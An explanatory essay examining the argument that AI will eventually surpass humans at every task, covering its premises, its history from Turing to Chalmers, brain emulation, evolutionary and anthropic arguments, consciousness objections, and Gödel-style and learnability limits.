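# Will AI eventually surpass humans at every task? The argument from the absence of anything special in the human brain

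## The argument, its premises and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that do things people use their minds for, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Machines already do many of these things better than people. People have asked whether machines will eventually do all of them better for about as long as computers have existed, and one common argument that they will starts from the human brain.

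The brain is a physical organ, and it produces or controls everything a person can do. Nobody has found a feature in it that gives people an ability a machine could not have. So a machine could, in principle, do whatever a person does. There is also no obvious reason to think that humans are the best that evolution or anything else could produce, so machines able to match people should also be able to surpass them. If engineers keep working on AI for long enough, they will build such machines. The argument includes no date, so someone who accepts it can expect the machines in two years or in two hundred.

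### The five premises

Written out, the argument looks like this.

1. Human abilities result from physical processes.
2. No special feature of the brain puts an ability out of a machine's reach. A special feature here means a property of human brains that makes some ability possible and that a machine could neither have nor replace.
3. What matters for performance does not depend on biological material. Performance is what a system achieves on a task, judged by its outputs, whether or not the system is conscious or understands anything. Philosophers call the general idea substrate independence: an ability depends on how a system is organised and not on its material.
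4. Human ability is not a ceiling, meaning a level of performance that no system can exceed.
5. Progress in AI continues long enough.

Conclusion: AI will eventually surpass people at every task.

Removing each premise in turn shows what it contributes. Suppose first that human abilities are not wholly physical, and that a soul or some other nonphysical mind steers the brain. Engineers might then copy every cell and get nothing that thinks. In *The Singularity* (2010), a long analysis of the case for superhuman AI, the philosopher David Chalmers called this objection perhaps the most important remaining form of resistance. He saw little evidence for it but did not consider the matter entirely settled.

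The brain could be physical and still have a special feature. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, ordinary computers will fall short at whatever those processes make possible. But a feature would count as special here only if machines couldn't have it too, and as Chalmers observed, engineers might build devices that exploit the same quantum processes. Premise 2 is also supported only by the fact that nobody has found a special feature, while the argument needs there to be none.

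Without premise 3, an artificial brain grown from living cells might match people while silicon computers never did. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) defended something close to this. In theory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time. Real machines have limited amounts of both, so Kelly argued that what a machine is made of affects which kinds of thinking it can do well in real time, and that very humanlike thought needs very humanlike tissue. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because premise 3 is about results, and a machine may get the same result in a way no human mind would. Kelly himself expected machines to think differently from people and considered that their main strength.

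Without premise 4, the argument shows only that machines can match people. Premise 5 is needed to conclude that machines will surpass people, rather than only that they could. Chalmers calls anything that might prevent this a "defeater", meaning a disaster such as a nuclear war, an unwillingness or a deliberate ban that stops people or machines from using their capacity to build intelligent systems. He admitted that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count as either.

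### Could match, will match, will surpass

People often confuse three conclusions that need different premises. The first three premises are enough to show that machines *could* match people, which is a claim about what is physically possible. The prediction that machines *will* match people also requires continued progress and human engineers clever enough to find a design that works. The existence of such a design does not guarantee that they can find it. The conclusion that machines will *surpass* people at everything further requires premise 4 to hold for every task. If people already perform even one task as well as anything can, this last conclusion is false, but that does not affect the other two.

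A person can accept that the brain is a machine and that silicon could do what it does, and still deny without contradiction that anyone will ever build such a system.

### Where the argument came from

Most parts of the argument were in place by the middle of the twentieth century. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which from their answers alone. To show that the material is unimportant, Turing cited the Analytical Engine, a computer that Charles Babbage had planned in the nineteenth century to run on wheels and cards. Given enough storage and speed, any digital computer can do what any other can, so the fact that brains and modern computers both use electricity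 matters little. When people objected that no machine would ever have a sense of humour or do something really new, Turing replied that they seldom offered any support and were generalising from the crude machines they had seen.

Turing also gave an early form of the argument from absence. Whenever we explain one operation of the mind in mechanical terms, someone will object that it was only a skin over the real mind. We can then strip off that skin, as from an onion, and explain the next one. Eventually we either reach a real mind or find that the last skin has nothing in it. Turing did not claim that this was proof. He called such passages "recitations tending to produce belief" and conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments, mostly replies to other people's objections. Much of the argument today still consists of persuasion and replies to objections.

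In 1950 Turing hoped only that machines would match humans and "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". A year later he expected that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". This explains how machines would pull far ahead of people once one of them was ahead, but not how the first one would get ahead.

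A generation later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He left open whether it would be a digital computer or a culture of brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. He discussed special features of the brain only briefly, calling Penrose's quantum proposal implausible and assuming for the rest of the paper that quantum effects play no important part.

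Chalmers then distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that, absent defeaters at each step, there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. The last step is not needed to argue that machines will surpass people. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the case as a talk, complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to say what the terms meant. The published article does define them. It still relies on a single scale of intelligence, but Chalmers acknowledged this assumption and showed how to avoid it by comparing specific abilities.

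Critics have divided the argument into much the same premises. In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Ceglowski gave a talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), mocking the fear of runaway AI. He began by listing six premises on which that fear depends: thinking minds exist; the brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter; many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level; computers can still get much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at electronic speed; and it would set about improving itself. Ceglowski thought most people would easily accept the premise about ordinary matter. To illustrate why human intelligence need not be the limit, he said that someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, yet motorcycles can, and evolution had no direct path to them. The last two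 premises are meant to show that the change would be sudden and catastrophic. The first four are close to the case that machines will eventually surpass people.

Kelly likewise listed five assumptions behind superhuman AI and answered each with a counterclaim. He objected to the argument's later premises, but granted that human thinking can be reproduced in any material if one ignores limits on time and memory.

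| Premise | Chalmers, defending | Ceglowski, listing what believers need | Kelly, objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities are physical | The brain is a machine | The mind arises out of ordinary physics | No objection |
| No special feature | People will be able to emulate the brain, that is, simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour | No soul and no extra quantum ingredient | No objection in principle |
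| Material does not matter | An emulated brain would count as AI | Electronic parts could reproduce the brain's behaviour | Cost and real time will limit thinking in other materials |
| No ceiling at the human level | AI will lead to AI+ | No physical law caps intelligence there | The limit might be humans, or just above them |
| Progress continues | No defeater intervenes | Computers have plenty of room to improve | Inputs to AI grow exponentially, its performance does not |

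Other versions of the argument have fewer premises. In a 2016 TED talk (transcript hosted by Amara), the writer and podcaster Sam Harris said that anyone who doubts superintelligent AI must find fault with one of three assumptions. The first, that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, combines the claim about physical processes with the claim about material.

The most direct recent version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. In the questions and answers published online with the book, they address the question *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* They reply that this seems unlikely and matters little. Brains are made of parts, they argue, and the parts nobody yet understands aren't magic. Even if some aspect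 of biological reasoning were very hard for machines to copy, they might do the same work differently, as IBM's Deep Blue found winning chess moves in a way quite unlike that of the world champion Garry Kasparov. This usefully corrects any version of the argument that depends on copying the brain, because a special feature would have to be impossible to replace as well as impossible to copy. But Deep Blue shows only that machines can play chess well by a different method, not that every human ability can be matched that way.

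### What "every task" can mean

Turing hid the players from the interrogator because he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Good's definition also covers only intellectual activities. On that reading, a machine could satisfy the claim without being able to fold a shirt. Read literally, though, "every task" includes surgery and plumbing. The argument from the brain extends to these tasks because the brain controls the hands, but a machine would also need hands to do them.

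Good and Bostrom both set the standard above the average person, requiring a machine to outdo the cleverest individual or the best brains. Beating the best person at each task is harder than it sounds, because no one is the best at everything and the machine would face different people at different tasks. An organisation would be a stronger opponent still. Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things badly. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Yet they can do things that no individual can, so a machine might beat every single person at every task and still lose to a large firm, at least until many copies of the machine worked together.

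Finally, the AI that surpasses humans might be one machine or many. Kelly pointed out that machines as a class have long beaten people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average human at everything they do. He expected the same of AI. The distinction between one machine and many is less clear for software than for physical machines. Good (1962) had already remarked that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one or several. ChatGPT supports his point, since it combines several models of different sizes behind one chat window, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

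The reading of "surpass humans at every task" that best fits the argument is that, for each task, mental or physical, some AI system outperforms the best individual person. This differs from general AI, or AGI, which is a single system that can do, or learn to do, about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, but need not outperform people at them.

### How developers train current AI systems

Turing estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write by hand a program able to play the imitation game if none of their work was wasted. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. He expected that its teacher would often know very little about what went on inside it. Developers now build AI systems in a similar way.

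Their basic tool is the neural network, a mathematical structure with layers of simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Developers feed the network examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm rather than a person adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a network for images, the first layers may learn to detect edges and deeper layers may learn to combine edges into faces. This method, called deep learning, matters for premise 2 because it lets people train a machine to do something without understanding how the brain does it.

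Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the network processes a huge amount of text, images or sound. A language model, for example, repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Because much of the material comes from the internet, it can include questions or answers from a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. This overlap, called contamination, can make a system's score overstate its ability.

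Post-training then refines the model. Developers may train it on further examples from one field, such as X-ray images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects what human judges prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct. A model trained only to imitate people has human work as its target, whereas one rewarded for correct answers can arrive at any method that succeeds, including one that no person has used. This kind of training requires a way to check the answers.

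Developers have also improved performance after training by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", and break a problem into smaller ones. To build agents, which can also take actions, developers add software known as scaffolding. It gives a model a memory, a web browser or the use of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. An agent's test results therefore depend on its scaffolding as well as on the model.

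## Philosophical arguments that a machine can do what a brain does

The best-known philosophical argument that machines can match people is that a good enough copy of a brain would do what the brain does, even if nobody understood how. However, developers train current AI systems without copying the brain.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers gives the argument three premises.

1. The human brain is a machine.
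2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI of at least average human intelligence.

It follows that there will be AI unless a defeater intervenes.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every organ of the body appears to be one, and Chalmers sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. The second premise relies on physics. If a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes to any desired accuracy, it can simulate whatever those processes make up. The third premise is nearly true by definition, since an emulation approximately reproduces a person's behaviour and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

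The simulation only needs to be approximate, which makes the task easier. A simulated brain would soon drift away from the original, as a weather forecast drifts away from the weather, and might order tea where the original ordered coffee. This drift does not affect the argument, which only needs a system as able as a person, though it would matter to someone who hoped to live on as a computer program.

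Some commentators on Chalmers's article doubted that anyone could emulate something as complex as the brain. In a later reply, Chalmers guessed that computers would simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, the remaining structure a century later, and the body and its surroundings a century after that. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Other commentators thought engineers would leave out something that human intelligence needs, such as a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could add it, either by giving the machine a robot body and intelligent company or, at greater expense, by simulating the surroundings along with the brain. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that designers would first need a complete psychology. But copying a brain requires little theory, and people might learn how thinking works by experimenting on the copy.

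Emulating brains can only bring machines to the human level, because past a certain point a better emulation copies the brain more faithfully without being more intelligent. Chalmers therefore thought that surpassing people would require another method, perhaps one found with the help of emulated brains running on fast hardware.

### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

The theory of computation contains a stronger claim related to the second premise. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Turing each worked out what it means to compute something. According to Turing's version of the Church-Turing thesis, a single universal machine can compute every function that people would naturally regard as computable. This thesis is about calculation, and by itself it implies nothing about rivers or brains. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a version that covers physical systems, now called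 the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The brain is a finite physical system, so by this principle a universal computer can simulate it.

The conclusion follows from the principle, so the remaining doubt is about whether the principle is true. It is a conjecture about the laws of nature, and a single physical process that no computer could simulate would refute it. Penrose thinks the brain contains such a process, while Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object that nobody can write an adequate mathematical model of a system as complex as the brain.

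Even if the principle is true, it supports only the claim that machines could match people, not the claim that they will. Deutsch's universal computer is a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, but for some problems the known methods are impractically slow. The principle also sets no limit on how long a simulation may take, and it provides no way to measure a living brain in enough detail to start one. Chalmers's argument, however, does not require a perfect simulation, or even a machine that is a computer in the ordinary sense.

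### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's second argument starts from evolution rather than copying. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical and nonmiraculous means, without intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before any engineer managed it.

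Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguished two versions of this argument. In one, researchers would rerun evolution on computers, breeding programs through variation and selection until something intelligent appeared. Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated the computing power this would take. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, they would have 10^24 neurons in total. Including birds, mammals and other animals would multiply that by ten. To simulate that many neurons through a billion years of evolution within a year, a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron was. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Even another century of growth in computing power at the usual pace would not have closed the gap.

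A sensible engineer would waste less effort than evolution did, because much of natural selection went into things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much effort this would save. They thought it might be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25, and doubted that it would be enough.

The other version treats evolution as evidence of how hard it is to produce intelligence. On this view, if a blind process did it, the problem cannot be extremely hard, and engineers will probably find a way to solve it. This avoids the first version's computing requirements, but it assumes that a problem evolution could solve is also one engineers can solve, which needs separate evidence. Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve.

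### The objection from luck

Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve would still live on a planet where it happened. We would therefore find that intelligence had evolved here whether it evolves easily or almost never. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. How much it weakens the case that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence.

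In a thought experiment that illustrates the question, God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

One answer uses the self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers of your kind. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails. Heads is therefore a hundred times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101. The other answer adds the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at the room number. Seeing the number cancels this advantage, so heads and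 tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption rescues Chalmers's argument when applied to evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so the assumption makes easy evolution vastly more probable, almost regardless of what biologists find. This is a very strong conclusion to draw from the mere fact that we exist. The same assumption would also make anyone who gives any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like us certain of it. With the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is not evidence for or against easy evolution, so we have to look at the details of evolutionary history.

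Some of those details suggest that the step from simple nervous systems to fairly sophisticated ones probably didn't take extraordinary luck. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve memory, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately from us. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, but this selection effect does not guarantee that they will also find it in animals that evolved it separately, such as octopuses.

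This evidence does not cover the origin of neurons or the final step to human-level intelligence. The shared ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once and could have been very improbable. No other living species has reached the human level, although humans may be the reason, since they have driven their nearest rivals to extinction. Octopus brains might also work in a way that does not scale up, just as a chess program cannot easily be adapted to other tasks.

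### Were there hard steps?

The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected ten-billion-year lifetime. He saw no direct connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took about as long, that would be an odd coincidence. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer, so it doesn't evolve in the time available on nearly all planets, and tends to appear late where it does. On this "hard-steps" model, our ancestors passed through one or more steps that would each normally take longer than the time available.

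The model also limits how much luck was involved. The economist Robin Hanson compared the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. In the rare cases of success, all the hard locks take about the same time, even one that would normally take a million years. The time left at the end is about as long as the time between hard locks. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, which is too many for its history to have included hundreds of hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

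There may have been no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that the early Earth was unfit for complex cells, animals and humans, and that each could evolve only once the global environment had changed enough. Humans would then have evolved late because the conditions they needed arose late. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation of it.

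Engineers building AI do not have to recreate the origin of life or of the complex cell, so they need only worry about improbable, or "hard", evolutionary steps between animal brains and human ones. Mills and colleagues compared eight earlier publications, all of which list *Homo sapiens* as a hard step, but they see anthropological grounds for questioning it.

Brains exist, so at least one arrangement of matter has human abilities, however unlikely it was to evolve. Our ancestors' luck affects only how easily engineers could find another such arrangement by searching. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, but after reading Shulman and Bostrom he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation. That seems right, since the difficulty of copying a design doesn't depend on how unlikely it was to arise. The achievements of trained neural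 networks are now more direct evidence of how hard the search is than octopus intelligence.

### Performance without consciousness

Many of the best-known objections to AI are about whether a machine would have a mind, and they are often directed at functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. On this view, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that makes a creature wince and avoid whatever injured it. If functionalism is right, anything whose states play the right roles has pains and beliefs, whatever it is made of, just as a mousetrap can be made of wood or plastic. Philosophers call this multiple realisability.

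Functionalism would be a good reason to believe in substrate independence, but it is a stronger claim than premise 3. A functionalist thinks that a silicon system with the right organisation would have the same mental states as a person. Premise 3 requires only that some such system could achieve the same results. Someone who believes that consciousness needs living tissue can still accept premise 3.

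Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle. They built a statistical model that combines theories of consciousness with evidence about a system. For current language models, its estimates of the probability that they have a capacity for consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories the researchers favoured and how they read the evidence. A language model would answer a chemistry question equally well whichever estimate is used. But Chandaria and colleagues also find that the features theorists associate with consciousness overlap closely with those general intelligence needs, so machines might acquire both together.

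Consciousness would be a special feature of the human brain if people could do certain things only because they are conscious, and if only living tissue could be conscious. Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is not physical, but he argued that even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, there is little reason to think that a machine could not reproduce its role.

### Searle, Dreyfus and Bishop

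In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back, and in time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese. A computer running a program also only follows rules about symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even though the man does not.

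The argument that machines will surpass people does not depend on whether Searle is right, because he assumes that the room answers perfectly. Ned Block raised a similar objection by imagining a machine that could seem intelligent without being so, because it only looks up stored replies. Chalmers sets both objections aside by measuring intelligence through outputs. He points out that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent or conscious.

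Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 objection does concern performance. He argued that human thought does not consist of following explicit rules about symbols, so no program that works by following such rules could reproduce it. Chalmers replied that the brain might still be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as networks of simple units do, and that engineers could build similar systems. Today's neural networks are such systems, so even if Dreyfus's argument is correct, it applies to an approach that no longer dominates AI.

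The computer scientist Mark Bishop tried to show that machines' lack of a mind limits what they can do. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (Bishop, 2020) combines Searle's Chinese room argument, the mathematical arguments of Lucas and Penrose, and Bishop's own argument about consciousness, "Dancing with Pixies".

The argument starts with a simple machine that cycles through three states in a fixed order. A counter can do the same if we let 0 stand for the first state, 1 for the second, 2 for the third, 3 for the first again, and so on. This also works for a computer running any program on a known input, because it too goes through one fixed sequence of states. A rock can replace the counter, since its physical state keeps changing without repeating. So if going through the right sequence of states were enough for consciousness, a rock would be conscious,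 and so would almost everything else. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes that no machine is conscious merely because it runs a program.

Whatever this argument proves about consciousness, it doesn't show that a machine can't perform as well as a brain. Somebody can label a rock's states as the steps of a computation only if they know the input in advance, so the rock can't answer a new question the way a computer can.

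Bishop nevertheless claims that an unbridgeable "humanity gap" separates the problem solving of machines from that of people. He cites several failures as evidence. Apple's assistant Siri misunderstood a request to add a litre of books to a shopping list. An image classifier mistook a specially altered toy turtle for a rifle from every angle. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after users had taught it to post racist abuse. Bishop argues that without understanding, machines will remain unable to transfer knowledge smoothly between domains. But these were failures of particular systems, and a single language model can now discuss law, write software and prove theorems.

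Bishop's use of the Chinese room also creates a problem for him, because the man in the room gives perfect answers without understanding Chinese. If that is possible, a lack of understanding does not by itself prevent good performance. If it is impossible, because answers that good require understanding, then Searle's story cannot show that machines lack understanding.

### Does the material matter?

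A stronger objection to premise 3 would give a physical reason why other materials cannot do what brain tissue does. The philosopher Paul Thagard suggested one in 2022, arguing that a mind depends on its substrate because real information processing takes energy and the amount depends on the material. An animal has to find enough food to run its brain, but a company can buy more electricity for a data centre, so energy would limit what machines can achieve only if some task needed more of it than anyone could supply.

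Rosa Cao, also writing in 2022, argued that functionalism could be true even if hardly any material other than brain tissue could realise a human mind. Philosophers often imagine replacing neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Cao pointed out that neurons do a great deal of chemistry as well as passing on electrical pulses, so anything that did the whole job might have to be very like a neuron. This is a good objection to building a brain out of substitute parts, but it does not rule out a machine that gets the same results through different internal processes.

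The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025) accept that brains compute but say that they do so in a special way, a view they call biological computationalism. In the brain, separate events such as nerve impulses take place within continuous physical processes, activity at one scale is inseparable from activity at others, and a limited energy supply shapes how the brain computes. Ordinary digital computers do not work like this. But Milinkovic and Aru are describing what consciousness may require, so a digital machine could lack all these features and still do a task better than a person.

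Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, ask which materials could support life or sentience. Their main example is a cloud of dust grains in electrically charged gas, which forms helical structures as long as energy flows through it. Without that energy the structures fall apart at once, whereas a computer simulation of them can stay paused indefinitely. Hinrichs and colleagues think that living things have a stake in keeping themselves going, unlike a program that can be paused. This difference may well matter for sentience, but a chess program can still win after being paused overnight.

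Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, also ties intelligence to physics, though not to any particular material. Fagan builds on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing information always costs at least a certain amount of energy, and extends it to other physical quantities. The resulting limits apply to brain tissue and silicon chips alike. Intelligence is then a ratio,

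χ = W / I,

where W is the physical work that a system brings about in its surroundings and I is the amount of information that it irreversibly processes on the way. This measures efficiency. A machine could have a much lower χ than a person and still outdo that person at every task, simply by processing far more information.

Together, Cao's and Thagard's points are a more serious problem for the emulation argument than either is alone. If an accurate emulation had to track the chemistry of every cell, it might need more computing power than anyone could provide, or take years to answer a simple question. A machine that works by a method needing less computation avoids this problem, but then the emulation argument no longer guarantees that it can have every human ability. People can't work out through philosophy whether such methods are good enough, so they have to build the machines and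 test them.

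## Mathematical arguments that machines cannot match people

Some critics think mathematics already shows that machines will fall short of people. Two of their arguments start from Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof. A third is about how hard it is to learn from examples, and a fourth is about systems whose past is a poor guide to their future. Much of the mathematics is sound, and the disagreement is mostly about what it implies for AI.

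### Gödel's theorem, Lucas and Penrose

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. The rules are explicit enough for a computer to apply, so a computer with unlimited time could list every theorem. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, we can construct a true statement that F cannot prove.

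This statement, G, amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which means that G is true.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result to argue that no machine can match human mathematical insight, and Penrose developed the argument in 1989. Suppose that everything a machine can prove follows from some formal system F. The machine cannot prove F's Gödel statement, but a person can follow the reasoning above and see that it is true. The same reasoning applies to every machine. This argument led Penrose to look for a process in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce.

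The person's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To do better than F, the person must also know that F is consistent. It is reasonable to believe that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but a machine that uses a stronger system can prove this too. Lucas and Penrose need a person to know that a system capturing all of that person's own mathematical reasoning is consistent. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), a core objection is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

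Mathematicians have sometimes been wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from logical axioms that seemed evident, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Anyone who had believed the Gödel statement for Frege's system would have been mistaken, because that statement is true only if the system cannot prove it, and an inconsistent system proves everything. Chalmers went further in a 1995 reply to Penrose, arguing that assuming we know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction, whether or not we are machines.

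Turing had considered the objection in 1950. He replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines, since another machine may be able to prove what the first could not. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence that amounts to "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can assert it consistently, but that does not make Lucas less intelligent than they are. A machine's inability to prove its own Gödel statement is therefore weak evidence that it is less intelligent than a person.

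The argument also depends on treating a machine as one fixed, consistent formal system, which current AI systems do not resemble. A language model makes mistakes and contradicts itself, so its outputs are not the theorems of any consistent system. It can also take in new axioms or new evidence from outside. Lucas could answer that a program is still a fixed set of rules, and that a complete list of its possible outputs would define a formal system of sorts. But Gödel's theorem does not apply to that system if it is inconsistent. A machine that makes mistakes and corrects them, as mathematicians do, can avoid the limit because it is not guaranteed to be always right. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, where he said that theorems like Gödel's show that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, but set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

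### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan turned a trade-off of this kind into a theorem. They define an AI system as something that receives an instance of a task, such as a program to check, and either answers or abstains by outputting "don't know". They then define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it abstains.
- A group of people trust the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
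- The system is human-level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance above zero of solving that instance too.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties.

The main example is the task of deciding whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it eventually stops on every input. Call the AI system A, and suppose for simplicity that A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. Someone writes a program that asks A whether the program itself is well-behaved. The program loops forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops if A gives any other answer.

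An accurate A can never answer "well-behaved", because the program would then loop for ever and the answer would be wrong. So the program always stops, which means it is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this proof, but A itself has to abstain.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that answer partly at random or may never finish. In that version, the program inspects a written record of what A did instead of running A. They also apply the theorem to planning and to searching networks. For some networks with about T points, a person who trusts A has a short proof that no route leads from one given point to another, but A needs at least about T steps to reach that answer. Letting A give probabilities doesn't help much either. If A always finishes and its stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones, A still always abstains on some program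 that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99.

The person has an advantage over A only because the person is not A. A second machine that assumes A is accurate can follow the same proof and give the right answer. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that upgrading A to solve its own puzzle only postpones the problem, because someone can write a new program that calls the upgraded system. But another machine can then solve the new puzzle. The theorem therefore does not contradict the claim that for each task *some* AI system outdoes the best person.

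The trick would also work on a person if a program could reproduce that person's reasoning. Someone could write a program that simulates a careful logician called Alice and loops for ever only if she says it is well-behaved. Colleagues who trusted Alice could see that the program stops, but she could not say so without being wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that people make mistakes and do not argue that human reasoning is superior overall. A machine that merely matched people would make mistakes too, so it would not be accurate in their sense, and the theorem does not rule out such a machine.

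The theorem also relies on a very strict definition of "human-level". A system could check millions of programs that no human expert could check and still not count as human-level because of one program written to defeat it. The theorem is more useful as a warning to anyone who hopes for a superhuman machine that people can safely assume is never wrong.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

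Another kind of argument is that a machine with human abilities could exist but that no one could find it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that human thinking is a form of computation, but argues that training a machine on data until it behaves like a person would take an impossible amount of time and data. If this is right, the methods that developers now use will not produce a machine that matches people.

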